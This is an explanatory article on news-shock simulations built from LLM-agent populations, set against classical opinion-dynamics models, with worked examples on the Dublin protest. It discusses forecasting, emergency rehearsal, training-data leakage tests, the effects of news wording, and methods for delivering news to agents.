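# Simulating how populations of LLM agents react to news events: method and evaluation

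## What a news-shock simulation is and what it is used for

A news-shock simulation is a computer experiment on public opinion. Researchers build a population of artificial people, show it a report of an event, and record how its opinions and behaviour change. Each artificial person is an *agent*, played by a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) from a written description. The report is the *news shock*, a dated piece of outside information that enters the simulation at a chosen *step*. A step is one round of simulated time, such as a day, and a *run* is one complete simulation from the first step to the last.

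Social scientists, and later physicists, have written formulas for the spread of opinion since the 1950s. Since about 2023, language models have allowed simulated people to take in an event as text, much as a newspaper would report it, and answer in text. Academic groups now build such simulations to study how attitudes spread, and political campaigns and emergency planners have begun to try them on practical questions.

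### One protest, 100 agents, two weeks

Suppose a researcher wants to know how news of a large anti-immigration protest in Dublin would affect opinions on immigration. The settings here follow *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), but the individual agent and his scores are invented. The population has 100 agents, and each step is one day. The report of the protest arrives on day 0, and the researcher records every agent's opinion daily from day 0 through day 14.

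Suppose one agent is a 58-year-old bus driver. His *persona* is a paragraph giving his age, job, politics and interests, which the program includes in every prompt it sends to the model for him. His *memory* is also text. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program stores what he read and wrote on earlier days and adds the relevant part to later prompts. The *network* determines whose posts he sees. Here he sees posts from about six other agents, most of them close by and a few chosen at random from further away, so a remark can spread across the whole population in a few steps. The *news feed* provides outside information. The *action* is whatever the program allows him to do in response, which here is writing a post; other simulators also allow reposting, liking and staying silent. The *readout* is the method the researcher uses to turn all this text into an *attitude score*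 from −1 (against immigration) to +1 (for it).

On day 0 the program prompts the model to write some reasoning and then a post, giving it the driver's persona, his memory, the protest report and his neighbours' latest posts. The model returns two sentences saying that he would not march himself but understands those who did. A second call rates the post at −0.35, with the model's randomness turned off so that the same post should always get the same score. The driver's stored opinion was −0.20 the day before. The program updates it using the new rating and his neighbours' posts, then adds his post to his memory and delivers it to the agents connected to him. It does the same for the other 99 agents, and the day ends. From day 1 on, the driver also hears about the protest from neighbours who are still writing about it. After the last day the researcher has 1,500 scored posts and can plot the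 average score, the spread, or any single agent's scores over time.

### The models that came before

A rule-based model would represent the bus driver as a single number, with a formula for changing it. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main formulas, four of which still serve as reference points. The examples below use one invented agent with a score of 0.2 and two neighbours with scores of 0.6 and −0.4.

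The simplest rule is averaging, which Morris DeGroot set out in 1974. At each step the agent adopts a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. Each agent's weights sum to 1. If the agent gives itself a weight of 0.5 and each neighbour 0.25, its next score is 0.5(0.2) + 0.25(0.6) + 0.25(−0.4) = 0.15.

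In a DeGroot model, repeated averaging brings the population to one shared opinion, as long as influence can travel from every agent to every other and agents keep some weight on their own view. Each step multiplies the remaining disagreement by a roughly constant ratio that depends on the weights. With an invented ratio of 0.8, about 4% of the original disagreement is left after fourteen steps, so the agents would nearly agree about immigration by the end of the fortnight, whatever happened in Dublin.

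Real populations go on disagreeing, and the model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 allows for this. It keeps the averaging but ties each agent to a fixed opinion $u_i$:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-\lambda_i)\,u_i$$

The number $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility to others. If it is 0.6 and the agent's fixed opinion is 0.4, the next score is 0.6(0.15) + 0.4(0.4) = 0.25, so the agent's score rises, whereas plain averaging lowered it. In *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020), the fixed opinion is the agent's first one, $u_i = x_i(0)$, which may reflect past outside influences on the group. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) allows the fixed opinion to come from the media instead, so a news event could enter the formula through $u_i$.

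Bounded confidence is a different explanation of lasting disagreement: people ignore views too far from their own. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, the agent averages over everyone whose opinion lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own, itself included:

$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i|}\sum_{j\in I_i}x_j(t),\qquad I_i=\{\,j:|x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the neighbour at 0.6 counts and the neighbour at −0.4 does not, so the agent moves to the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4. Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues let agents meet in random pairs. If the two are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, each moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other:

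$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\mu\,[x_j(t)-x_i(t)]$$

With $\mu$ = 0.25, two agents with opinions of 0.2 and 0.6 move to 0.3 and 0.5 when they meet. Agents at 0.2 and −0.4 don't change their opinions. In both versions, a wide confidence bound produces consensus, while a narrow one leaves separate clusters that no longer influence each other. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, with a very large population and evenly spread starting opinions, consensus is certain once the bound exceeds half the width of the opinion scale.

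News is awkward to represent in these models. Starnini and colleagues also describe a 1968 model by Michael Taylor that adds outside sources such as the media, but each source is a number too, and each agent has a constant for how strongly that number pulls on it. To put the Dublin protest through Taylor's model, the researcher must first choose a value for the protest, say −0.7, and the weight the bus driver gives it, say 0.1. The driver's opinion of −0.20 then starts to move at a rate of 0.1 × (−0.7 + 0.2) = −0.05 per unit of time. A news-shock simulation is supposed to find out which way an event pushes opinions, how hard, and whose opinions it affects, but here the researcher has put in most of that by hand.

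### What language models add, and what they hide

An agent driven by a language model can read the text of a news report. The same text can push a bus driver one way and a student the other without the researcher specifying either response in advance, and a change of wording or a denial from the police can alter the result. *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a compact example that simulates how fake news spreads. Each day, the program gives the model an agent's personality traits, education level, previous opinion and a summary of past conversations. It asks for a tweet, a 1 or 0 for whether the agent believes the story, and a reason. Liu and colleagues criticize older models for reducing a person's reasoning about a topic to one sentiment score, and the written reasons give researchers something to inspect.

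Replacing rule-based agents with language-model agents means losing an explicit update rule. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) write the rule-based models in a general form, in which the change in an agent's attitude is a function of its current attitude and the messages it receives. In DeGroot's model that function is one line of algebra, so a researcher can prove what it leads to, or change one weight and see the effect. With language-model agents the function is the whole neural network together with the prompt, and nobody can write it out. The reason an agent gives for its score is also generated text, and may not describe what produced the score.

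In Liu and colleagues' simulation, every agent ended up believing a false political story, while about 43% ended up believing a false science story. They interpret this as consistent with earlier evidence that political falsehoods travel faster among real people. That may be right, but the final scores don't show why the agents believed the political story. It may have been persuasive, the prompt may have encouraged belief, or the model may accept most of what it reads about politics. When a DeGroot population becomes unanimous, by contrast, the cause is known to be averaging.

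The approach is young. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a virtual town and let them plan their days and talk to each other, but did not compare the results with real data. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) made that comparison a few months later in *S³*, using social networks reconstructed from real posts, with 8,563 users for gender discrimination and 17,945 for nuclear energy. Their system predicted changes in users' attitudes to nuclear energy with 83.9% accuracy, and whether users would pass the event on with 69.5% accuracy. In 2024 Mou and colleagues added trigger news to simulations of social movements such as #MeToo. By 2026 several simulators were built around events. *GASim* (2026) injects news at preset steps, such as the resignation of the US national security adviser Michael Flynn, and *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*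 (2026) uses both major events and daily news. In *IntervenSim* (2026) the news sources are also agents, so coverage and public reaction influence each other. *POSIM* (2026) is a tool for authorities to test interventions on real episodes of public controversy.

### Forecasting opinion

Gao and colleagues list prediction, explanation and policy support among the uses of social simulation. A simulation good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another. Prediction requires the most numerical accuracy, because a forecast has to get the direction, size and timing of a change right for a specified population and date. Any error in the starting level or in one large subgroup carries directly into the forecast.

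Election campaigns already run news-shock simulations, though not under that name. Ahead of the 2026 US midterms, Republican strategists used simulated voters from the company Aaru and the MiroFish platform, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Operatives load polls and news stories into MiroFish and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war might change what voters do.

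There is little public evidence that such forecasts are accurate. Aaru feeds its agents the kind of news their real counterparts would probably see. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article on the election-forecasting site Silver Bulletin, the company's model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin on the eve of the 2024 election, and she lost all four. Three days before the vote, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning overall, close to Silver Bulletin's own 48.2%, so this one election is limited evidence of how accurate the model is. The article also summarizes academic work in which simulated Democrats and Republicans tend to differ too little from each other. This is more worrying for news simulations, because partisans often read the same event in opposite ways, and a simulated population with smaller party differences will probably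 miss some of that.

The site's founder, Nate Silver, also objects that a model can infer a hard-to-reach group's views from past patterns, but only contact with the group's members will reveal a recent shift in opinion. Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, replies in the article that the technique can't be dismissed in general because academics' simple versions failed. His company averages predictions over several models and prompts, and it did better than one academic method in a comparison he supplied. But he would not expect other data to beat asking people how they will vote.

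Campaigns also use focus groups, which are small moderated discussions among voters. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) set out when a party could reasonably simulate one. They rule out simulation when the aim is to see how voters make sense of an issue together, because models tend towards agreement, slip out of their personas and lose minority views. They accept it for comparing messages or scenarios, with requirements that depend on how the party will use the results. Prompted personas are enough for internal brainstorming, but operational choices require agents built from data on real voters, sometimes with a round of human correction. For paid advertising or voter targeting, the simulation can suggest what to test, but the party needs live evidence to justify what it runs.

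Novelli and colleagues consider simulations suitable for scenario stress tests, including tests of how voters would respond under changed political conditions. But they also warn that simulations often become unreliable after scandals, leadership changes and major policy shifts, because they cannot adapt quickly enough to new norms. News shocks are very often events of this kind, which suggests that a campaign can use a simulation to collect objections it had not thought of, but should not trust the simulated percentages. In an interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli added that language models reproduce average behaviour well and outliers badly, although outliers matter in politics because they influence other people. In a networked simulation this error would compound, since the outliers' posts would also be missing from other agents' feeds.

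### Rehearsing a response

Rehearsal requires less numerical accuracy. An organisation practising its response to an event needs to see the kinds of reaction it will face in reality, and it needs the simulation to rank its options roughly correctly. An error of ten points in average opinion matters little if the simulation still exposes the weak spot in the plan.

The best-documented case is in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), which describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency-preparedness team. In the first prototype, which was close to a news-shock simulation, 100 agents playing students received an official lockdown announcement and shared their responses over a small social network, so that the team could study how misreadings spread. The team thought the problem was important but did not trust the simulation, because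 nobody could check it. The staff had little access to social media data from earlier emergencies, and some of the conversation would have taken place in private channels.

The researchers then simulated the crowd leaving the annual graduation ceremony, which they could observe directly. The simulation grew from 500 agents to 3,000 and finally to nearly 13,000, the size of the real event. When they watched the May 2025 ceremony, they found a large omission in the earlier versions, which had no family members. More than half of those present were family and friends, many students went looking for them afterwards, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats.

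After the researchers added families, the team judged that the simulated exit time matched the roughly 20 minutes they knew from experience, and began simulating emergencies. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the agents by 23%, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The team revised its coordinator guidance and wrote separate procedures for different types of emergency. Opening the exit had the clearest simulated benefit, and that option went to a feasibility review.

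Li and colleagues conclude that the simulations were more useful for getting people to reason together about a plan than for forecasting. When staff saw something wrong on the screen, such as every agent walking at the same speed, they shared knowledge they had not mentioned in interviews. The study covers one institution, includes no real emergency, and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. In addition, a language model chose the agents' destinations and wrote their messages, but a rule-based controller moved the agents through the stadium. A match between the simulation and an ordinary exit is therefore probably better evidence about aisles and walking speeds than about how the agents would react to a bomb-threat announcement. That reaction is the part that resembles a news shock, and the team had been unable to check it in the first prototype.

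### Testing a theory

A researcher testing a theory can tolerate wrong levels as long as the comparison between runs is right. Two sets of runs that differ only in the supposed cause should differ in outcome because of that cause. The classical formulas provide theories to test in this way. For example, bounded confidence implies that a post doesn't change the view of a reader whose opinion is too far from the poster's, so a researcher can show agents posts at increasing distances from their own views and look for the distance at which their views stop changing. Novelli and colleagues accept this kind of "what-if" use, provided the researcher states the conclusion as conditional on the model's assumptions.

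Liu and colleagues ran a test of this type on official corrections. An extra agent, playing a government spokesperson, refuted the fake story once, several times or not at all. Without a refutation, all the agents believed the story at the end, compared with 93.3% after one refutation and 90% after several. Liu and colleagues conclude that early and repeated correction works best. However, all the averages they report are multiples of one-thirtieth, and in a population of 30 the difference between one refutation and several is a single agent. The timing is better evidence for their conclusion. On the paper's own measure, it took twice as long for half the population to believe the story when the spokesperson repeated the refutation.

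## Choosing the news event and writing it down

The researcher first chooses an event and writes the report that the agents will read. Both choices limit what the simulation can show. If the model learned in training how the event turned out, a close match with history may come from recall. If the report already describes the public's reaction, the agents may simply repeat it.

### Real or invented, before or after the cut-off

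Researchers can compare a simulation of a real event with the polls, posts and market prices that followed it. An invented event doesn't allow that comparison, but the researcher controls every detail of it, and no model's training data can include its aftermath. Invented events therefore suit tests of theory, which compare simulated runs with each other. Anyone who wants to forecast real opinion has to show at some point that the simulation works on real events.

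A model can recognise an experiment even when the news event is invented. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) showed six models the instructions from published agent simulations and asked what each simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents may then reproduce findings the model has read in the scientific literature. They were criticising an experiment in which agents had to settle on a shared word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply*, answer that contamination alone can't explain the results, which also included collective biases and tipping points. The game also rewards every word equally, so there is no right word to remember. That defence doesn't apply as easily to news, because an invented protest resembles thousands of reported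 ones, and a model has surely read how people usually react to them.

A model's *training cut-off* is the date after which it has seen no training text. A real event from after that date has a record, and the model can't have learned its aftermath in training. But the most capable models have the latest cut-offs and so the fewest usable events, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Comparing several models requires events later than all their cut-offs.

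### How recall passes for prediction

*Leakage* occurs when the model recalls from its training data how an event turned out instead of reacting to the event. For example, *GASim* gives its agents the news that FBI director James Comey was dismissed in May 2017. The training data of a model with a late-2023 cut-off includes some of what journalists, pollsters and ordinary users wrote about Americans' reactions in the following months. When a researcher sets the simulation in May 2017 and asks the agents for their opinions, the model's weights still contain what it learned about later years. If the simulated curve follows the real one, the researcher can't tell whether the agents worked out a reaction from the news or the model reproduced the one described in its training data.

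The training data don't have to contain the researcher's exact question. Any text written between the event and the cut-off can carry the outcome, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain. They represent partial recall as a mixture of the honest prediction $P_{\text{hon}}$ and the true outcome $Y$:

$$P=(1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}}+w\,Y$$

Here $w$ is the share of the answer that the model recalls. The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest error, so the squared error falls by a fraction $w(2-w)$. Recalling half the answer removes 75% of the squared error, and recalling 30% removes 51%. Zhang and Stadie derived this for yes-or-no forecasts, but the same algebra applies to an attitude score. In an invented example, real opinion moves by −0.10 after an event, while an honest simulation gives −0.02. With half the answer recalled, the simulation gives −0.06,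 and its squared error drops from 0.0064 to 0.0016. So partial recall can make a poor simulator look accurate. Under this model of recall, the distortion is largest when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it heavily, as with many news shocks.

Many researchers instruct the model to use only what people knew on the date in question. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on nine models and about 470 forecasting questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in error between questions settled before the models' cut-offs and questions settled after them. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. The older questions were only slightly easier for human forecasters, whose average Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on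 the newer one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24.

Reading the agents' explanations doesn't help much either. About 98% of the models' written reasoning in that study contained no reference to later facts, but the gap remained.

### Testing for leakage

The easiest way to test whether a model already knows the outcome of an event is to ask it what happened next. A correct answer proves that it does, but a refusal is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked three models to recall published results from six sets of survey questions, and they declined all 180 times. He then named the survey again, removed the option of answering "unknown" and demanded a best recollection. The two models that complied came closer to the true figures than they had with a neutral request, by 18% in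 one case. Doudkin concludes that the models weren't reproducing the published tables, but that some weaker form of recall may have helped them.

Asking the persona what it knows is no safer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. The personas denied knowing them in all 96 questions put to each of two models. Under the same instruction, personas also rated real items and made-up ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their made-up counterparts on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, but it appeared in all five models tested. Some of it may come from the made-up names sounding less real, and Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison.

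Another test is to change the names and dates and see whether the agents react differently. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) gives the example of a model that assesses Boeing's risks from its 2018 annual filing and could draw on the later 737 MAX scandal. Replacing "Boeing" is meant to prevent this. But a model may still recognise a famous event from its details, and names also carry legitimate information. If the Dublin march takes place in an invented city, the agents also lose Ireland's housing shortage and party politics. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) found that anonymising financial texts removed a substantial amount of real context, and found little evidence that leakage had been helping. A worse match after the names change therefore doesn't prove leakage. Swapping one country for another can also change how readily agents believe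 a story, which the section on acceptance covers.

The strongest simple test is to use events from after the cut-off. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had 30 simulated traders read transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates. Across 293 conferences from 1998 to 2026, disagreement among the traders correlated at about 0.5 with later market volatility. Collodel reports that the result also held for conferences from January 2025 onwards, which the model had not seen in training. This is some evidence against recall, but the bank holds about eight conferences a year, so the sample from January 2025 to March 2026 has only about ten, too few to measure a correlation precisely.

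Comparing scores before and after the cut-off can also mislead in both directions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy at predicting survey results as the number of randomly sampled respondents who would give the same accuracy on average. One model was worth 345 respondents on the much-cited General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on six other survey programmes, which looks like memorisation. Yet the sixteen models did better overall on 250 poll questions asked after their training (7 to 49 respondents) than on the older surveys (6 to 23). The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models are more accurate. Looking only at the overall scores would have hidden the possible memorisation of the General Social Survey.

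Zhang and Stadie found the opposite error. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cut-off, so no answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, because their general knowledge was more up to date for the weeks just after training. The same effect could make a simulation look contaminated when it isn't.

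A better design gives the same event to models with different training cut-offs. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with questions settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024. DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have known, so general ability doesn't explain its earlier advantage. In a news-shock simulation, the researcher can take an older and a newer model from the same family and test both on an event that only the newer one could have read about, then on an event too recent for either. If the newer model follows real opinion more closely only on the first event, leakage is the likely reason.

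Published cut-offs are approximate. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) notes that models sometimes produce specific information about events after their stated cut-off. It is safer to quiz the model on dated facts, month by month, and choose an event from well after the point where it stops answering correctly. The quiz should grade the model's answers, because its claims about what it knows are separate from its ability to answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) measures both for that reason.

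Finally, the researcher can reverse the outcome. If the real government approved a plan, the agents read that it rejected the plan. Agents that still produce the historical reaction are probably drawing on memory. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which models answered from memory even when the text they were given contradicted it. However, an agent that believes everything it reads will always pass this test. A model could also take the direction of the reaction from the text and its size from memory. And agents may doubt a reversal because it is implausible, even if they don't remember the real outcome.

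### One event or a stream of news

If a simulation uses a single event, the researcher can attribute any difference from a control run to that event. A stream of news is more realistic, and a simulation that covers several years almost certainly needs one. But with a stream, someone has to choose the items, and it is difficult to tell which of them changed opinion.

The CURE (China–U.S. Relation Evolution) dataset, built for *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*, combines major events with daily news. Its builders took 258 events from 2021 to 2025 from China Briefing, a policy-information site. A typical entry is one line describing an event, such as the 12 May 2025 agreement to cut reciprocal tariffs to 10%. For daily news, they searched the *Guardian*'s public archive for articles on politics, the economy, technology and the environment that contained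 the words "China" and "U.S.", and collected more than 30,000. They then kept the 14,650 articles that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, classified as contributing to the evolution of relations between the two countries.

The builders sorted this material into 20 quarters, each of which is one step in the simulation. The number of major events varies by quarter, with 5 in the fourth quarter of 2022 and 32 in the second quarter of 2025. Every agent receives all the major events of the quarter. The model also selects a few daily articles that fit the agent's persona and recent memory.

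The method is cheap and easy to copy, but it has weaknesses. The simulated Americans get their daily news from a single British newspaper. The filter discarded more than half of the articles, and the model used for filtering was released in 2025. It had probably read what happened later in many of these disputes, so it may have favoured stories that became important. Anyone copying the method should have people check random samples of the accepted and rejected articles. Leakage is also a concern because most of the period falls before the training cut-off of any recent model.

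Deepak John Reji wrote a timeline for the Dublin march in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, with an entry for each of the fifteen simulated days, starting on 26 April 2025, the day of the march. Reji graded each entry at one of three levels of evidence, so that an analyst can separate reactions to verified events from reactions to context that Reji inferred. A researcher can also rerun the simulation with only the verified entries. If the result changes, the inferred entries contributed to the original result.

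Reji's agents also receive up to 1,200 characters of live web search results about the march. A search run months later can return pages written after the simulated day. A date filter only partly solves this, because web pages often carry wrong dates and publishers edit them later. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split models' explanations of their forecasts into separate claims, weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast, and calculated the share of the total weight that rested on information from after the permitted date. On questions too recent for any of the three models to have seen, the share was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search. A saved and checked archive is therefore safer than a live search.

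The researcher's choice of events can also introduce hindsight. *GASim* uses five news injections to cover about seven months of argument over Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Anyone choosing five items in retrospect knows which stories mattered, and that knowledge alone can improve the simulation's match with real opinion. One remedy is to fix a selection rule, such as the most-read political story of each week, before looking at the opinion data.

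### Length and source

Giving agents only the headline takes less computation, because the program has to send the text to the model again for every agent. It also matches what many real people read. A full article adds qualifications and opposing quotations. The full text is necessary when the question concerns the wording itself, as in Collodel's study, which is meant to let a central bank test a statement before publishing it.

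Giving every agent the full article makes the population too well informed, and simulated people tend to know too much already. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a local topic, but the figure among real respondents was 56%. A reasonable compromise is to give the article to agents whose personas follow the news and only a headline to the rest.

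Naming the source lets agents distrust it, as readers do, but it also brings in whatever the model associates with the name. Lee and colleagues found that real companies and civic organisations with poor records still scored 0.44 points higher than invented ones. A real newspaper's name might give a report a similar advantage. Researchers who are not studying trust in the media can avoid this problem by using the same plain attribution, such as "a national newspaper", in every version.

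### Wording that supplies the reaction

*GASim* prints the news it injects, so readers can see how much of the reaction is already in the text. One of its events is the 2024 controversy over Jiang Ping, a vocational-school student who was accused of cheating after she came 12th in an international mathematics competition. The first item opens with "Don't look down on the poor youngsters!" A later one begins "How disrespectful to Jiang Ping!" before reporting that 39 finalists had questioned her result. The same injection continues with "Shocking Viral News" and a critic's case against her, including the remark that cheating would not be difficult. The agents therefore read a defence of her and a case against her in the same step. If their average attitude then changes, a researcher cannot tell whether the finalists' letter, the critic's evidence or the emotional wording changed it.

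Some of the calmer items have a worse problem, which is that they reveal public reactions or later events. In the series on the clothing company H&M and cotton from Xinjiang, an item about a company statement of 31 March 2021 adds that it "was not well received by Chinese netizens", although the simulation is supposed to produce the public reaction itself. The item before it reports that China had dropped out of H&M's top markets "by mid-2021". If the items run in their numbered order, the agents read about mid-2021 before they read about the March statement. Choosing a model with an earlier cut-off would not remove this kind of leakage, because the researchers wrote it into the news items.

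The agents' instructions add to the effect by listing possible positions, such as the belief that suspicion of Jiang Ping comes from prejudice against women. *GASim* was meant to imitate polarised social media, where people do write like this, so the choice is defensible for that purpose, but it makes the results harder to interpret. *GASim* had its highest correlation with real opinion on the 2024 Jiang Ping affair. Its language-model agents ran on Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023 according to Meta, so those agents were not recalling the affair. The wording and selection of the news could explain the match, as could the real opinion data from the first ten steps, which the researchers used to train the rest of the system.

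Wording has a more mechanical effect in Reji's simulator, which counts words such as "arson", "attack" and "deportation" in each day's entry. Each occurrence raises an agent's belief that immigration is a security threat by up to 0.06, so two can raise it by 0.12 in the most reactive agents. Changing "arson" to "fire" therefore changes the agents' beliefs by formula, regardless of how the language model interprets the sentence.

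### One event in four versions

A researcher can separate the effect of the event from the effect of the writing by preparing several versions of the same news item. The town, the decision and all the numbers in the example below are invented. Each version has 43 words. The last column shows how much the population's average attitude score had changed a week later, and a minus sign means a move against immigration.

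| Version | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The Department of Integration said on Tuesday that it will house 120 asylum seekers in the former Harbour Hotel in Dunmorrow from 1 June. The contract will run for twelve months. About 200 people attended a public meeting on the plan last week. | −0.06 |
| Loaded | Dunmorrow shock! The Department of Integration admitted on Tuesday that it will cram 120 asylum seekers into the former Harbour Hotel from 1 June. The contract drags on for twelve months. Some 200 people packed a public meeting on the plan last week. | −0.15 |
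| Irrelevant | The Department of Transport said on Tuesday that it will install 120 bicycle stands beside the former Harbour Hotel in Dunmorrow from 1 June. The trial will run for twelve months. About 200 people attended a public meeting on the plan last week. | −0.01 |
| Reversed | The Department of Integration said on Tuesday that it will not house 120 asylum seekers in the former Harbour Hotel in Dunmorrow from 1 June. The cancelled contract covered twelve months. About 200 people attended a public meeting on the plan last week. | −0.04 |

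The change after the irrelevant item, −0.01, combines the effect of reading any official announcement of this length with any change that would have occurred anyway. Subtracting it leaves −0.05 for the neutral item and −0.03 for the reversed one. The loaded item reports the same facts as the neutral one, so the −0.09 difference between them is the effect of wording.

The reversed item shows whether the agents are responding to the decision or only to the subject. Opinion falls whether the department opens the hotel to asylum seekers or cancels the plan. Lee and colleagues separate two such effects in their ratings by taking half the sum and half the difference, which also works here. Half the sum of −0.05 and −0.03 is −0.04, the effect of mentioning asylum seekers at all, and half the difference is −0.01, the effect of the decision. A researcher who had run only the loaded item would have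 reported that the decision moved opinion by −0.15.

This calculation assumes that the subject has the same effect in both versions and that approving and cancelling the plan have equal and opposite effects. The second assumption may not hold for real people, because a cancellation could please opponents less than an approval angers them. Comparing the neutral and loaded items requires neither assumption, but the loaded text must not add any facts. Before the first run, a few people who don't know the purpose of the study should read both items and list the facts they find in each.

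## Delivering the news to the agents and updating their opinions

Once the researcher has written the report, the program has to deliver it to the agents and turn their reactions into new attitude scores. Simulators do this in very different ways, and some choices determine part of the result before any agent reads the report. For example, if every agent reads it on day 0, opinion moves on day 0. If the update formula draws scores towards the middle, the population becomes more moderate whatever the news is.

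### Telling every agent at once

The simplest way to deliver news is to broadcast it to all agents. In *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, Reji's simulator of the Dublin march puts the same description of the march into every agent's prompt, so differences in how agents react can't be due to some of them missing the news.

The drawback of a broadcast is that it reaches every agent at once, whereas some real people hear about a protest days later from a colleague, and some never hear of it. The first jump in the agents' opinions will therefore probably be too large and too early. This matters little for an emergency alert sent to every phone, but a good deal for a tariff agreement.

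### Letting agents choose what to read

*Debiasing International Attitudes* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates American opinion of China from 2005 to 2025. Each year, 50 agents each receive a random list of 50 headlines, pick five that suit their interests, politics and media habits, and read those articles in full. The list omits the names of the outlets because the model might otherwise choose articles based on stereotypes about the outlets' politics. However, this also prevents agents from choosing a newspaper before a story, as many people do.

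Every article had "China" or "Chinese" in its headline or subheading, so no agent could go a year without reading about China. When asked for their opinion at the end of each year, very few agents answered "don't know", which Sukiennik and colleagues attribute to the compulsory reading. A researcher can reduce the problem by mixing in headlines on other subjects and allowing agents to read nothing.

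*Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* compares agents that receive major events by broadcast, choose 24 daily articles from a random 100, or do both. The agents rate China from −10 to 10 each quarter. Without discussion among agents, the error in the average attitude was 1.16 with the broadcast alone, 1.45 with self-chosen articles alone and 0.92 with both. Adding discussion to both lowered the error to 0.58.

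The simulator's builders argue that agents who receive only the major events are prone to artificial consensus, but their figures only partly support this. The error in the spread of opinion was 1.41 when agents received only the broadcast of major events, 1.16 when they also chose their own articles, and 1.72 when they only chose their own articles. These differences are hard to interpret because raising the number of agents from 100 to 200 increased the error in the average opinion from 0.58 to 1.50, as much as removing all the news did. The benchmark was Tsinghua University's index of relations between the two countries rather than a poll.

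### Starting with a few agents

A third method is to give the news to one or a few agents and let them pass it on. In Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, one of 128 agents starts with a report of a protest or an attack in the Philippines and shares it with its five neighbours. The program then prompts each neighbour to decide whether to share the report too. The number of sharers follows an S-shaped curve, as in an epidemic, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

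Part of that curve comes from the rules. The program asks an agent again at every step, once for each neighbour that has already shared the report, and an agent that says yes can't reverse its decision. Tian and colleagues found that their 32 personality profiles fell into two groups, which agreed to share about 5% and 82% of the time. A reluctant agent with three sharing neighbours has about a 15% chance of sharing per step and about an 81% chance over ten steps, as long as it still has someone left to tell. Repeated asking eventually turns most refusals into agreement, and in the equations Tian and colleagues fitted to the curve, the only stable outcome is that everybody shares.

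The model's caution also affects what spreads. The agents in that study, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5, shared peaceful protests more readily than violent attacks. In *MOSAIC* (2025), agents engaged more with factual news than with false news, whereas studies of real networks have found that false news travels faster. The paper suggests that safety training may make the models reluctant to pass on doubtful or harmful content. A rumour or a report of violence may therefore spread too slowly in a seeded simulation. The set-up matters too. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025), Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues varied the network, the personas and the rule for spreading, and the share of agents affected ranged from zero to 83%.

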